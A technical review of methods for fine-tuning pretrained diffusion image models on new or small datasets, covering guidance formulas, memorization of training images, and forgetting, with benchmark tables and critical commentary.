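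On the car collection, retention worked better with generated images than with all 1.2 million real ImageNet photographs. This is surprising, because real photographs should be at least as good for practising on. Even with 5,000 generated images, retention beat ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues think that generated images reflect more precisely what the base model has learned. If so, retention works by keeping the network close to its old behaviour, and better coverage of the space of images matters less.

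Diff-Tuning also works with light fine-tuning. On four collections, the average FID was 14.66 for full fine-tuning, 13.59 for DiffFit, 12.46 for Diff-Tuning when training all weights, and 11.72 for the two methods combined. DiffFit therefore benefits from explicit retention even though it trains few weights, because those weights can still change substantially.

Generation takes no extra compute, because fine-tuning produces an ordinary adapted model. With classifier-free guidance, each step takes the usual two passes through the network. The extra compute is needed earlier, when the base model generates the stock of images.

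### The base model as a guide

Classifier-free guidance pushes each step away from the adapted model's prediction without a label. Domain Guidance replaces that prediction with one from the frozen base model:

guided estimate = f_base(x_t, t) + w (f_new(x_t, t, c) - f_base(x_t, t))

With w above 1, each step overshoots in the direction that leads from the old data to the new. Anyone with an adapted model and its base can use the formula without more training. For a full fine-tune, Zhong and colleagues measured these averages on seven benchmark collections at w = 1.5:

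| | Classifier-free guidance | Domain Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 13.69 | 11.55 |
| DINOv2 distance | 363.58 | 292.62 |
| Precision | 0.559 | 0.646 |
| Recall | 0.604 | 0.590 |

Recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones in feature space. Zhong and colleagues say that recall does not suffer, which is roughly true on average, but on fungi it dropped from 0.711 to 0.638. The DINOv2 distance on fungi more than halved, from 326.77 to 151.39. The new images of fungi therefore look much more like real ones but cover less of the real variety.

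They offer two explanations. The first uses Bayes' rule. Since p(x_t | target) / p(x_t) is proportional to p(target | x_t), Domain Guidance equals classifier-free guidance plus an extra push:

(w - 1) × slope of log p(target | x_t)

This push moves the picture towards images that are more likely to belong to the target data. Zhong and colleagues argue that it draws samples to the core of the target distribution and away from outliers.

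Whether the samples gather near the core of the target depends on where the source data lie. In the example with N(0,1) and N(3,1), Domain Guidance at w = 1.5 produces N(4.5, 1), which misses the target mean by 1.5. The formula pushes samples away from the source, and nothing stops them at 3. If the source is as broad as N(0, 100), it already covers the target. The density that the formula is meant to sample, proportional to p_target^1.5 / p_source^0.5, then has a mean of 3.01 and a variance of 0.67, so the samples gather near the core. Zhong and colleagues illustrate their argument with a two-dimensional example where 5 target clusters lie in an area among 100 source clusters, which resembles the broad case.

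ImageNet is broad, and the method improved the scores on all seven collections, including paintings. A set of chest X-rays may be more like the narrow case. If so, guidance would exaggerate the differences between X-rays and photographs, so a lower guidance weight might be safer.

The second explanation is that the adapted model gives poor guidance because it has learned too little about the target data without labels. Adapted to cars, DiT-XL/2 had an FID of 6.57 with labels and 22.8 without. To show why more data should help, Zhong and colleagues prove that a density estimated from N samples has an expected error of at most 1/sqrt(N). But the proof assumes that the noise density stays below about 1, which can be false when noise makes up less than 16% of the blend. At high noise, a density over 4,096 numbers is so close to zero everywhere that an error of 1/sqrt(N) would be far larger than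 the density itself. The theorem also assumes that the samples come from the distribution being estimated, so it doesn't apply to estimating the distribution of a collection of cars from ImageNet photographs.

Their experiments are more informative. When they trained a separate unlabelled guide on the birds, more training made it worse. They also tried base models of different sizes as guides, again on birds:

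| Guide | Adapted DiT-L/2 (300 million weights) | Adapted DiT-XL/2 (700 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| The adapted model itself | 15.20 | 5.32 |
| Base DiT-L/2 | 6.56 | 3.85 |
| Base DiT-XL/2 | 8.80 | 3.52 |

The smaller adapted model did better with its own base as the guide than with the larger base model. This suggests that a good guide needs to do more than estimate its data well, since otherwise the larger base should have been the better guide for both adapted models. Perhaps an adapted model and its base make similar mistakes, which partly cancel when the formula subtracts one estimate from the other.

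Domain Guidance takes two passes per step, like classifier-free guidance, but one of them goes through the base model. After full fine-tuning, that means keeping two complete models in memory. With a LoRA, one copy is enough, because the adapter can be switched off for the guiding pass. Zhong and colleagues did this with two publicly available style LoRAs for the text-to-image model SDXL. The CLIP score for matching the prompt rose from 27.23 to 35.24 for a chalkboard style but only from 34.89 to 35.03 for a yarn style. For a model fine-tuned on birds with DiffFit, FID fell from 4.98 to 3.66.

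The adapted model also no longer needs to be trained without labels. Using all 24,000 training steps for labelled images lowered the FID on fungi from 12.22 to 11.60.

### Training the guidance into the model

Bahram, Shateri and Granger (2025), in *DogFit*, remove the second pass by teaching the adapted model to produce the guided estimate directly. DogFit changes the training target from the true noise e to

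e' = e + (w - 1) (f_new(x_t, t, c) - f_base(x_t, t))

and treats the correction as a constant when it updates the weights. Training needs an extra pass through the base model, but generation needs only one pass per step. This halves the computation, from 732 to 366 TFLOPs in Bahram and colleagues' measurements.

The correction contains the model's own current output, so it grows as the model learns. If e* is the best estimate without guidance, training settles where

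f_new = f_base + (e* - f_base) / (2 - w)

At w = 1.5, this is Domain Guidance with a weight of 2, so the guidance in the basic version is stronger than the value of w suggests. Bahram and colleagues begin the correction partway through training and can leave it out at high noise, which may keep the guidance from reaching that strength. A second version takes w as an input, so users can adjust the guidance after training, and computes the correction from the model's output at w = 1, which removes the feedback.

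The table below gives the average scores of two ImageNet models, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, on five labelled collections. SiT-XL/2 is closely related to DiT-XL/2 but uses a different formula to mix image and noise.

| Method | Passes per step | DiT, FID | DiT, DINOv2 | SiT, FID | SiT, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 2 | 14.46 | 311.03 | 10.73 | 280.94 |
| Domain Guidance | 2 | 13.09 | 245.31 | 11.16 | 240.32 |
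| DogFit | 1 | 12.34 | 246.01 | 10.91 | 252.29 |
| DogFit with adjustable w | 1 | 12.63 | 248.03 | 10.48 | 240.06 |

On DiT, DogFit matches the quality of Domain Guidance with half the computation. It has a better FID, but that lead disappears when the distance is computed from DINOv2 features. The two scores in each table row also come from different trained models, because Bahram and colleagues started the correction after 12,000 steps for FID and after 6,000 for DINOv2.

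On SiT, the FID advantage of using the base model as a guide largely disappears. Domain Guidance and basic DogFit both have slightly worse FID than classifier-free guidance, though their DINOv2 distances are still better. On a collection of unlabelled faces, DogFit raised SiT's FID from 7.63 to 12.44 but lowered its DINOv2 distance from 335 to 278. FID is a weak measure for faces, so the DINOv2 result is more trustworthy, but the benefit clearly depends on the base model and the measure.

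DogFit achieved its best FID when it applied the correction only in the lower half of the noise levels. Bahram and colleagues reason that the base model's variety is useful while the overall layout forms, especially when the old and new images have similar structure. This agrees better with Huang and Ren than with the chain of forgetting.

DogFit also works with DiffFit, which reduces the number of trained weights to 0.75 million. Using DiffFit instead of training the full model raised DogFit's FID from 10.64 to 11.86 on food and lowered it from 16.32 to 15.80 on paintings.

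### Giving each new class an old label

None of these methods matches new classes to similar old ones. If the first mushroom species in a new collection reuses ImageNet's first label, it starts from what the model learned about the tench, a fish. Wasserstein-Aware Transfer, which Huang and Ren based on their analysis, starts each new class from a similar old one.

The base model generates fewer than ten images for each old class. The program then computes the Wasserstein distance between each old class and each new class, and finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. Each new class takes the label of the old class it is matched with, and ordinary fine-tuning follows. The matching takes one or two minutes.

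The matching works on the compressed grids, so matched classes may have similar colours and layouts without being related. A brown mushroom on a forest floor could get the label of a brown animal. One-to-one matching also requires at least as many old classes as new ones, so it can't be used unchanged to move from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 10,000 species.

At generation time, the base model again serves as the guide, but this time it receives the matched label:

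guided estimate = f_base(x_t, t, c) + 1.5 (f_new(x_t, t, c) - f_base(x_t, t, c))

If the label "agaric" now refers to a new species, each step moves away from what the base model would generate for that label and towards the new species. Like Domain Guidance, this takes two passes per step and requires both models in memory.

Huang and Ren used the same training set-up as Zhong and colleagues, so the two sets of FID scores can be compared. The Diff-Tuning scores here are the published ones.

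| Collection | Classifier-free guidance | Diff-Tuning | Domain Guidance | Wasserstein-Aware Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10.93 | 6.05 | 9.25 | 9.01 |
| Scenes | 14.13 | 9.01 | 11.69 | 9.76 |
| Fungi | 15.29 | 13.64 | 12.22 | 11.55 |
| Caltech objects | 23.84 | 23.69 | 23.05 | 23.40 |
| Birds | 5.37 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.55 |
| Paintings | 19.94 | 13.85 | 16.76 | 13.43 |
| Cars | 6.32 | 5.37 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
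| Average | 13.69 | 10.73 | 11.55 | 10.73 |

Diff-Tuning and Wasserstein-Aware Transfer tie on average, and Diff-Tuning needs only one model at generation time. Both methods that use the base model as a guide do better than Diff-Tuning on fungi, but Diff-Tuning is well ahead on food. Wasserstein-Aware Transfer has a better average DINOv2 distance than Domain Guidance (257.71 versus 292.62). Its biggest FID gains over Domain Guidance were on paintings and scenes, which is surprising because the method is based on finding similar classes and ImageNet has few close matches for these images.

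A better guide helps partly by making up for a short sampling run. On birds, Domain Guidance lowered FID by 5.09 points with 25 steps, 1.85 with 50, and 0.92 with 100. At 100 steps, it also scored better than Wasserstein-Aware Transfer (3.35 against 3.66). A user who can run more steps would therefore gain less from either method.

### Correcting the source model without retraining it

Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Diffusion Models*, leave every weight of the base model unchanged and work out what correction would turn its output into the target's. Let p be the density of the source data and q the density of the target data. Because both kinds of image receive noise in the same way, the density of noisy target images is

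q_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) × average of q(x_0) / p(x_0)

where the average runs over the source images x_0 that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. Taking logarithms and then slopes gives

target slope = source slope + slope of log( average of q(x_0) / p(x_0) )

The base model supplies the first term, and the second is an exact correction. Domain Guidance instead adds a push whose strength the user has to choose. In the worked example, the ratio q/p is exp(3x_0 - 4.5), its average is exp(3 sqrt(a) x_t - 4.5a), and the slope of that average's logarithm is 3 sqrt(a). Adding this to the source slope, -x_t, gives the target slope, -(x_t - 3 sqrt(a)). The method therefore gives a mean of 3, whereas Domain Guidance gave 4.5.

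The method, called the Transfer Guided Diffusion Process, learns the ratio by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If both sets are equally large and the classifier gives a probability s that an image comes from the source, the ratio is (1 - s)/s. A second network, h(x_t, t), then learns to predict the average ratio from noisy source images. Two further loss terms use the target images directly, one by comparing the noisy distributions and the other through ordinary denoising.

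Each generation step takes a pass through the base model, plus a forward and a backward pass through h to compute the gradient of log h. The extra computation depends on the size of h, which can be much smaller than the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report that the method beat fine-tuning in two tests that did not involve images, one on two-dimensional points (with 10,000 source samples and 10 to 1,000 target samples) and one on electrocardiograms.

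The ratio itself is the difficulty for an unseen category. Even when the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(3,1), half of the average ratio comes from source numbers above 3. Only about one source number in 740 is that large, so a training set for h could easily miss most of them. If the source data contain no fidget spinners, the classifier will give every source image a ratio close to zero, and only the two extra terms, which rely on the few available target images, can train h to steer toward the target.

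## How few images are enough, and when does the model copy them?

The number of images a model needs depends on what it has to learn. Five photographs of one malamute can show its face and markings, and a text-to-image model can already generate malamutes sitting, running and sleeping. The same photographs don't show how the breed varies, because they include no other coats, ages or builds. To learn a style, the model has to find what pictures of different subjects have in common. To learn a category, such as fidget spinners, it has to learn what the members share and how they vary. In every case, a model can also get a low training loss by reproducing its training images.

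### Three to five photographs of one object

The 2022 DreamBooth paper introduced DreamBench, the standard test for individual subjects. It has 30 subjects (objects, soft toys and animals) with 25 prompts each. The original DINO scores of 0.67 for DreamBooth and 0.57 for Textual Inversion come from this test.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, 2024) tested three methods on the same 30 subjects, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four to six photographs of each subject. They generated 100 images per subject and averaged the scores over five random seeds. They measured variety with LPIPS, which compares neural network features of two images and is meant to reflect how different the images look to people.

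| Method | Likeness (DINO) | Match to prompt (CLIP) | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.649 | 0.233 | 0.629 |
| DreamBooth | 0.614 | 0.246 | 0.611 |
| LoRA | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.650 |

The more closely a method reproduces the subject, the less it follows the prompt. A near-copy of a training photograph of a dog is no use if the prompt asks for that dog on a beach. *MINDiff* (2025) adds a setting that lets users weaken the subject's influence after training, so that an overfitted DreamBooth model follows the prompt better.

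On current models, one photograph may be enough, with no training on the subject. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) lists DreamBench DINO similarities of 0.66 for LatentUnfold and 0.63 for OmniControl, two FLUX-based methods that work this way. Those are close to the original DreamBooth score, although DreamBooth's score differs by 0.05 between the two tests above. FLUX.2-klein accepts reference pictures directly. *CRAFT* (2026) gives the unmodified model an average of 8.62 out of 10 on OmniContext, a test of generating images from references, compared with 8.07 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

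Fine-tuning is still useful when the likeness must be exact. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) argues that general subject-control methods for the earlier FLUX models need extra training on a particular subject to reproduce it faithfully.

### Likeness rises, falls and rises again

When Wu and colleagues tracked DreamBooth during training, the likeness, measured by DINO similarity, rose quickly, fell as noisy patterns spread over the pictures, and then recovered. By the time it recovered, the model could produce little except its training images. With more training images, the noisy phase started later and was milder.

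They explain this with a simplified model of training on a single image x'. Suppose the fine-tuned model treats all possible images as a bell curve around x' with standard deviation s. Its best guess at the clean image is then

estimate of x_0 = x' + k (x_t - sqrt(a) x')

k = sqrt(a) s^2 / (a s^2 + 1 - a)

where a is again the share of signal in the noisy input x_t. If s is zero, k is zero too, and the model returns x' whatever the input. If s is very large, k approaches 1/sqrt(a), x' cancels out, and the estimate is just the noisy input made brighter. The noisy phase lies between these extremes. The model has narrowed its range to a few images, so most inputs are far from anything it expects, but s is still large enough for leftover noise to pass into the picture. As s shrinks, the noise disappears and copies remain.

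The formula is only a rough model. Wu and colleagues estimate s at about 4.8 after 1,000 steps, several times the normal spread of values in Stable Diffusion's compressed images. But a simple experiment supports the general idea. When they ran the whole denoising process on a blank input, the base model left it almost unchanged, while models fine-tuned on one or five images turned it into one of their training images.

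Their remedy adds randomness to the weights. At every training step, the program draws a new value for each chosen weight from a bell curve with a trainable mean and width. This makes it harder for the network to learn to copy the training images exactly. At generation time the program uses the means, so the model runs as fast as before. For LoRA, likeness rose from 0.542 to 0.618, the prompt score from 0.252 to 0.261, and variety from 0.650 to 0.678. Since all three improved together, part of LoRA's poor likeness must have come from damaged pictures rather than the trade-off.

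### Why small sets lead to copies

Unlike the ideal denoiser, a real network learns broad patterns first. To copy, it must also learn to move a slightly noisy image towards the nearest training image, and this takes longer when there are more training images.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* that the number of training steps before copying starts is roughly proportional to the number of training images. They trained networks of about 500 million weights on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. They also trained two networks on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common, and gave both the same starting noise. For a while the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Then each network's faces began to drift towards those in its own training set.

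The same pattern appeared when Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained on 8,192 images, using 16 per step. After 8,192 steps, the generated pictures were about as different from the training images as the training images were from each other. After 262,144 steps, the average similarity had doubled, and some pictures were clear copies.

That early stopping point allows one training step per image. If the same ratio held for very small sets, five photographs would allow only five steps, while DreamBooth typically takes about 1,000. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for sets that small, but the comparison suggests why stopping early works poorly with a handful of images.

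*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) describes a window in training after the model starts producing good pictures and before it starts copying its training images. In networks trained from scratch on faces, this window exists only above a certain number of training images. With fewer, the model is already copying by the time its pictures look good. A pretrained model learns faster, so it may need fewer images to have such a window, but these experiments don't test that.

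Copying depends on the size of the training set and the network, as well as on repetition. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* reports that larger sets delayed copying even when every model had seen each of its images equally often. Larger networks start copying sooner, a result that *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) confirms. This suggests that training fewer weights should reduce copying, and *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes copying by LoRAs as relatively weak under standard training. Studying it reliably required repeating selected images many times in the training data. This is reassuring for ordinary LoRAs, but training for a long time on five photographs can produce the same repetition.

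### Catching a copy

For small photographs, Favero and colleagues used the same test as Dodson and colleagues, which compares a generated image's distances to its two nearest training images. This test suits varied collections, but if all five training photographs show the same dog on the same sofa, a near-copy of one is also close to the others, and the test may miss it. For Stable Diffusion, Favero and colleagues used SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, and showed pictures with a similarity above 0.5 as examples of copying.

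In *Domain-Studio*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models from scratch on 10, 100 or 1,000 images. They flipped some images left to right during training, a common way to add variety to a small training set. They then measured the LPIPS distance from each of 1,000 generated images to its nearest training image. A distance of zero means an exact copy.

| Training images | Babies | Babies, mirror images included | Churches | Churches, mirror images included |
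|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Many of the apparently new churches were mirror images of the training photographs. A search for copies therefore has to include every transformation that the training program applied. With 1,000 training images, adding mirror images to the search made almost no difference, so the models were copying less, although their pictures lacked fine detail.

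### Ten images of a new domain

Starting from a pretrained model helps a great deal. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on human faces on ten photographs of babies, and after 3,000 to 4,000 steps it produced a range of babies, not just the original ten. But the babies had similar hair and expressions, and images generated from different starting noise grew more alike as training continued.

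Their method, DomainStudio, tries to preserve the differences between pictures. At each step, the base model and the adapted model both estimate the clean versions of the same batch of noisy images. For each image i, the program computes the cosine similarity between its estimate and every other estimate in the batch, and converts the similarities to probabilities:

p_i(j) = exp(sim(i, j)) / sum over k of exp(sim(i, k))

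The extra loss is the sum over i of KL(p_i_new || p_i_base), where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the base model's estimate of one face has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others, which give probabilities of 69% and 31%. If the adapted model draws all three faces identically, both probabilities become 50%, and this face adds about 0.08 to the loss. If both similarities rise by the same amount, the probabilities do not change, so there is no penalty. The method therefore preserves relative differences but still lets the pictures become somewhat more alike.

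DomainStudio also separates each image into coarse structure and fine detail by taking averages and differences of neighbouring pixels. It applies the same loss to the fine detail alone, and adds a term that trains the model to match the detail in the ten training images.

To measure variety, Zhu and colleagues grouped the generated images by nearest training image and averaged the LPIPS distances within each group. A model that copied its training images exactly would again score zero. They compared DomainStudio with ordinary fine-tuning and with seven methods for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator.

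| Ten images of | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best GAN method | DomainStudio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.599 |
| People in sunglasses | 0.527 | 0.581 | 0.604 |
| Raphael's paintings | 0.466 | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| Haunted houses | 0.590 | 0.620 | 0.628 |
| Landscape drawings | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.706 |

DomainStudio's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is substantial for faces, but its lead over the best GAN method is small, often smaller than the variation between groups. Quality improved as well, with an FID of 34.75 against 2,500 real photographs of people in sunglasses, compared with 38.01 for the best GAN method (lower is better). However, the babies and the people in sunglasses come from FFHQ, the face dataset the base model was trained on, so neither is an unseen category. The method also trains the whole denoiser, although its loss could in principle train an adapter.

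Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ten pictures of wrecked cars, using DomainStudio and DreamBooth, and asked for trains and houses in the same condition. DomainStudio drew wrecked trains and houses, but DreamBooth put wrecked cars in the pictures. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the second term in DreamBooth's loss trains the model on its own pictures of the general class. That term didn't prevent the mistake. Ten pictures don't determine whether the new word means a style ("wrecked") or a subject ("this kind of car"), so the loss has to favour one reading.

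High variety does not always mean the adaptation succeeded. On watercolour pandas, Textual Inversion scored higher for variety than DomainStudio (0.744 versus 0.519), but its pandas were not in the style of the training images.

### Fifty images of a crack or a disease

Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, adapted FLUX.2-dev to two specialist categories, cracks in magnetic tiles and a rare condition in chest X-rays. For each category, they trained a rank-64 LoRA for 200 steps on about 50 images that all had the same short caption. They assume that the model had learned little about these categories in pretraining, but both datasets are public and may have been in its training data.

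The generated images were judged by how useful they were for training a classifier. It learned to recognise each category from the 50 real examples plus varying numbers of generated ones, and was tested only on real images. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. F1 combines the two. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs, so it measures how well the classifier ranks images from least to most suspicious.

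| Generated images per real one | Tiles, F1 | Tiles, PR-AUC | X-rays, F1 | X-rays, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.407 | 0.848 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| 20 | 0.235 | 0.311 | 0.537 | 0.741 |
| 20, no real examples | 0.310 | 0.375 | 0.439 | 0.738 |

For tiles, both measures improved, so the classifier learned something from the generated cracks. For X-rays, the higher F1 is misleading. The original classifier found only 13% of cases at its standard cutoff but ranked the images well, so a lower cutoff would have found more cases without any generated images. With four generated images per real one, recall rose to 74%, but the ranking got worse.

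On tiles, the classifier trained without real cracks did better than those trained on every mixture of real and generated images, although Dushenev and colleagues write that generated images work best alongside real ones. They don't compare their method with repeating, flipping or rotating the 50 real images, which might have produced some of the same gain.

They also do not search for copies. They show that the distances between pairs of generated images are distributed much like those between real images, and conclude that the generator is diverse. But a generator that picked one of its 50 training images at random each time would produce almost the same distribution.

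### Thousands of chest X-rays

*LiteDiff* used far more data to adapt Stable Diffusion to X-rays. It trains 3% to 4% of the denoiser's weights, with two other networks guiding the training. A small autoencoder, trained beforehand on X-rays, is used to penalise differences in anatomy between real and generated images. The second network learns to distinguish real X-rays from generated ones, while the adapters learn to produce images that it classifies as real.

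On the VinBigData collection, FID fell from 341.8 for the unadapted model to 148.2. Without the anatomy penalty, it was 215.2. The other two collections gave similar scores, 144.9 for NIH ChestX-ray14 and 185.6 for a smaller set of pneumonia images. FID also improved with the amount of training data:

| Training images | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 262.1 | 40 minutes |
| 4,000 | 237.6 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
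| 7,500 | 190.3 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 10,000 | 163.9 | 3 hours 23 minutes |
| 15,000 | 148.2 | 5 hours 4 minutes |

Every run made ten passes through its data, so the largest set had both 7.5 times as many images and 7.5 times as much training as the smallest. The results therefore don't show that X-rays need 15,000 images. Training on the smaller sets for as many steps as the largest would separate the effect of more images from the effect of more training.

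An FID near 150 is also poor, and the unfamiliarity of X-rays may not be the main reason. *LiteDiff* reports 102.6 on Food-101, whose subjects Stable Diffusion can certainly generate. DiffFit scored 6.96 on the same dataset with a different base model. *LiteDiff* claims better efficiency than full fine-tuning but concedes that full fine-tuning may produce better images, and it gives no full fine-tuning FID for comparison.

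### Do the pictures show what defines the category?

A generated picture can look like a blood cell but show the wrong type. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, tested for this by adding generated images to small training sets for classifiers. Their methods add some noise to a real photograph and let Stable Diffusion 1.5 remove it. Real Guidance uses the unmodified model and, in the tests below, adds little noise. Diff-Aug and Diff-Mix use a model fine-tuned with Textual Inversion and a rank-8 LoRA, and Diff-Mix also places the subject of one class in a photograph from another. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier labelled correctly.

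| Test, with real images per class | Real images only | Real Guidance | Diff-Aug | Diff-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 5 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| Birds, 10 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| Aircraft, 5 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 40.6 |
| Blood cells, 5 | 60.0 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Blood cells, 25 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 79.1 | 70.4 |
| Skin lesions, 50 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Fine-tuning helped with birds and aircraft, but on medical images, slightly altering the real images with the unmodified model usually worked better. The fine-tuned model produced cells that looked convincing overall but did not reproduce the nucleus shape and staining that identify each type. The same fine-tuned model was still useful in GIF, a method that adjusts the starting noise to get more informative pictures, which reached 87.3% with 25 blood cells per type.

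"Five images per class" also means different amounts of data depending on the number of classes. Five photographs of each of 200 bird species give the model 1,000 pictures from which to learn beaks and feathers, while five of each of eight cell types give it only 40. The medical categories are less familiar to the model and also have fewer images in total, and the test doesn't show which difference matters more.

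Having more images in total does not guarantee good results either. On Semi-iNat, which has 9,721 photographs of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, Diff-Aug lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 32.9%. Diff-Mix raised accuracy slightly, from 55.0% to 55.4%, when the classifier only had to name the order, a much broader group than species. The diffusion model had learned roughly what the organisms look like but not the details that distinguish closely related species.

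Newer base models did worse with the same fine-tuning recipe. On the five-image bird test, Diff-Aug's accuracy was 60.4% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 48.7% with version 2.1 and 44.7% with version 3.5. The newer models produced sharper pictures but lost small markings. Choosing a recipe separately for each model might reverse the accuracy ranking.

These results also show that copying can improve FID, where lower scores are better. On the five-image bird test, Real Guidance had an FID of 6.5 and Diff-Mix 13.0, although Diff-Mix was far more useful to the classifier. Real Guidance changed the photographs so little that its pictures covered only about 5% of the variety in the real images.

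### What theory can say about numbers

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning*, prove that pretraining reduces the number of target images a model needs. They assume that the source and target tasks share a compact description of the prompt or label, and that the model has already learned to compute it. With m target images, the expected error is then at most about

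best error possible with that description + C log(m)^3 / m

where C grows with the complexity of the denoiser. For large m, the last term shrinks almost in proportion to the number of images. For small sets, it is no help. With natural logarithms, log(m)^3 / m is 0.83 at five images, rises to 1.34 at 20, and is back to 0.84 at 150. The true error need not follow this curve, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer 150 images to five. It also leaves out methods such as LoRA, which Cheng and colleagues expect to need fewer images because they restrict the denoiser.

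More images can't correct every error. Yu and Yu (2026), in *On the Limits of Latent Reuse in Diffusion Models*, study a model that keeps the compressed image space it learned from the source data. They treat the source and target images as lying near two flat surfaces in a space with many dimensions. If the compressed space has at least as many dimensions as the target surface, the part of the target that it misses is proportional to

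sin^2(θ_1) + sin^2(θ_2) + ...

where the θs are the angles between the two surfaces. An angle of zero costs nothing. At 30 degrees, a quarter of that direction is lost, and at 90 degrees all of it. The resulting error remains however many target images there are and however powerful the denoiser is, and it weighs most at low noise, where the model draws fine detail.

Real autoencoders are not flat projections, so the formula can't predict the loss for a particular model. But before collecting more blood cell images, a user can pass the existing ones through the autoencoder and check whether the output preserves the nucleus and the staining.

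## What does a model lose when it learns one new thing?

Fine-tuning a model on photographs of one dog can make it worse at generating other dogs. While developing DreamBooth, Ruiz and colleagues noticed that as the model learned a particular subject, it slowly lost the ability to generate other members of the same class, a problem they called language drift. It is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data.

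DreamBooth measured how much fine-tuning on one subject, such as a particular dog, makes a model's images of other members of its class resemble that subject. The paper fine-tuned Google's Imagen model on 15 subjects, prompted each adapted model for ordinary members of the subject's class, and compared the results with photographs of the subject. The average DINO similarity was 0.664 after plain fine-tuning and 0.493 with prior preservation, the paper's remedy, so "a dog" looked less like the dog in the photographs.

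That test covers only the subject's own class. The model uses the same weights to generate images of other classes, such as volcanoes and teapots. In *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) looked for damage to those other classes.

### Ten models, five photographs each

They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately to ten subjects: a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bike and a car. Each model trained for 1,500 steps on about five photographs. The main DreamBooth models use LoRA, although the original method trains every weight. These models include prior preservation unless noted otherwise.

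The base model could already draw lamps and cats, so none of the ten subjects is an unseen category. Learning a category missing from the source data might require larger changes to the model and cause more forgetting, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Laria and colleagues took 10,000 prompts written by real users, most of them unrelated to the ten subjects the adapted models had learned. The base model and the adapted models generated an image for each prompt from the same starting noise. Many of the adapted models' images differed from the base model's, some only in colour or detail, but a few had completely different content that no longer matched the prompt. DreamBooth caused similar shifts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Sana.

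However, a small change to the weights can turn the same noise into a different but equally good picture. The shifts looked much the same when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision without training the model further. To find lost abilities, researchers therefore need a test with right answers.

### How a diffusion model classifies a photograph

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned the denoiser itself into such a test, with no extra training. Take a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and two candidate prompts, "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees". The program adds noise to the photograph and runs the denoiser once with each prompt. The correct prompt should help it to estimate the noise, so its error should be smaller. After many draws of noise at different levels, the program picks the class c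 with the lowest average error:

error(c) = average of || e - f(x_t, t, c) ||^2

It can also convert the errors to probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(-error(c)) / sum over all classes k of exp(-error(k))

The formula is Bayes' rule for equally likely classes. It uses the negative error in place of log p(x | c), the log-probability of the photograph given the class, which is too hard to compute.

The error varies much more between draws of noise than between prompts. Suppose one draw gives errors of 0.210 and 0.208 for the two breeds, and another gives 0.350 and 0.347. The second breed has the lower error both times, by a similar margin, so the program tests every class with the same draws. Middle noise levels are the most informative, probably because the prompt matters little at low noise and little of the photograph is left at high noise.

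With Stable Diffusion, the method takes about 1,000 seconds to classify one photograph when there are 1,000 possible classes, so Laria and colleagues used only about 500 photographs from each of seven datasets.

### Losses across unrelated classes

The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly, averaged over the ten adapted models. The last column shows the drop in the worst-affected class, in percentage points.

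| Dataset (test photographs per class) | Base model | DreamBooth, all weights | DreamBooth, LoRA | Worst class drop, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50) | 81.60 | 69.86 | 75.92 | 32.4 |
| STL-10 (50) | 93.00 | 87.04 | 91.30 | 18.6 |
| Pets (14) | 86.87 | 79.11 | 82.61 | 36.4 |
| Food (5) | 71.09 | 61.50 | 65.48 | 56.0 |
| Flowers (5) | 50.00 | 43.18 | 46.61 | 64.0 |
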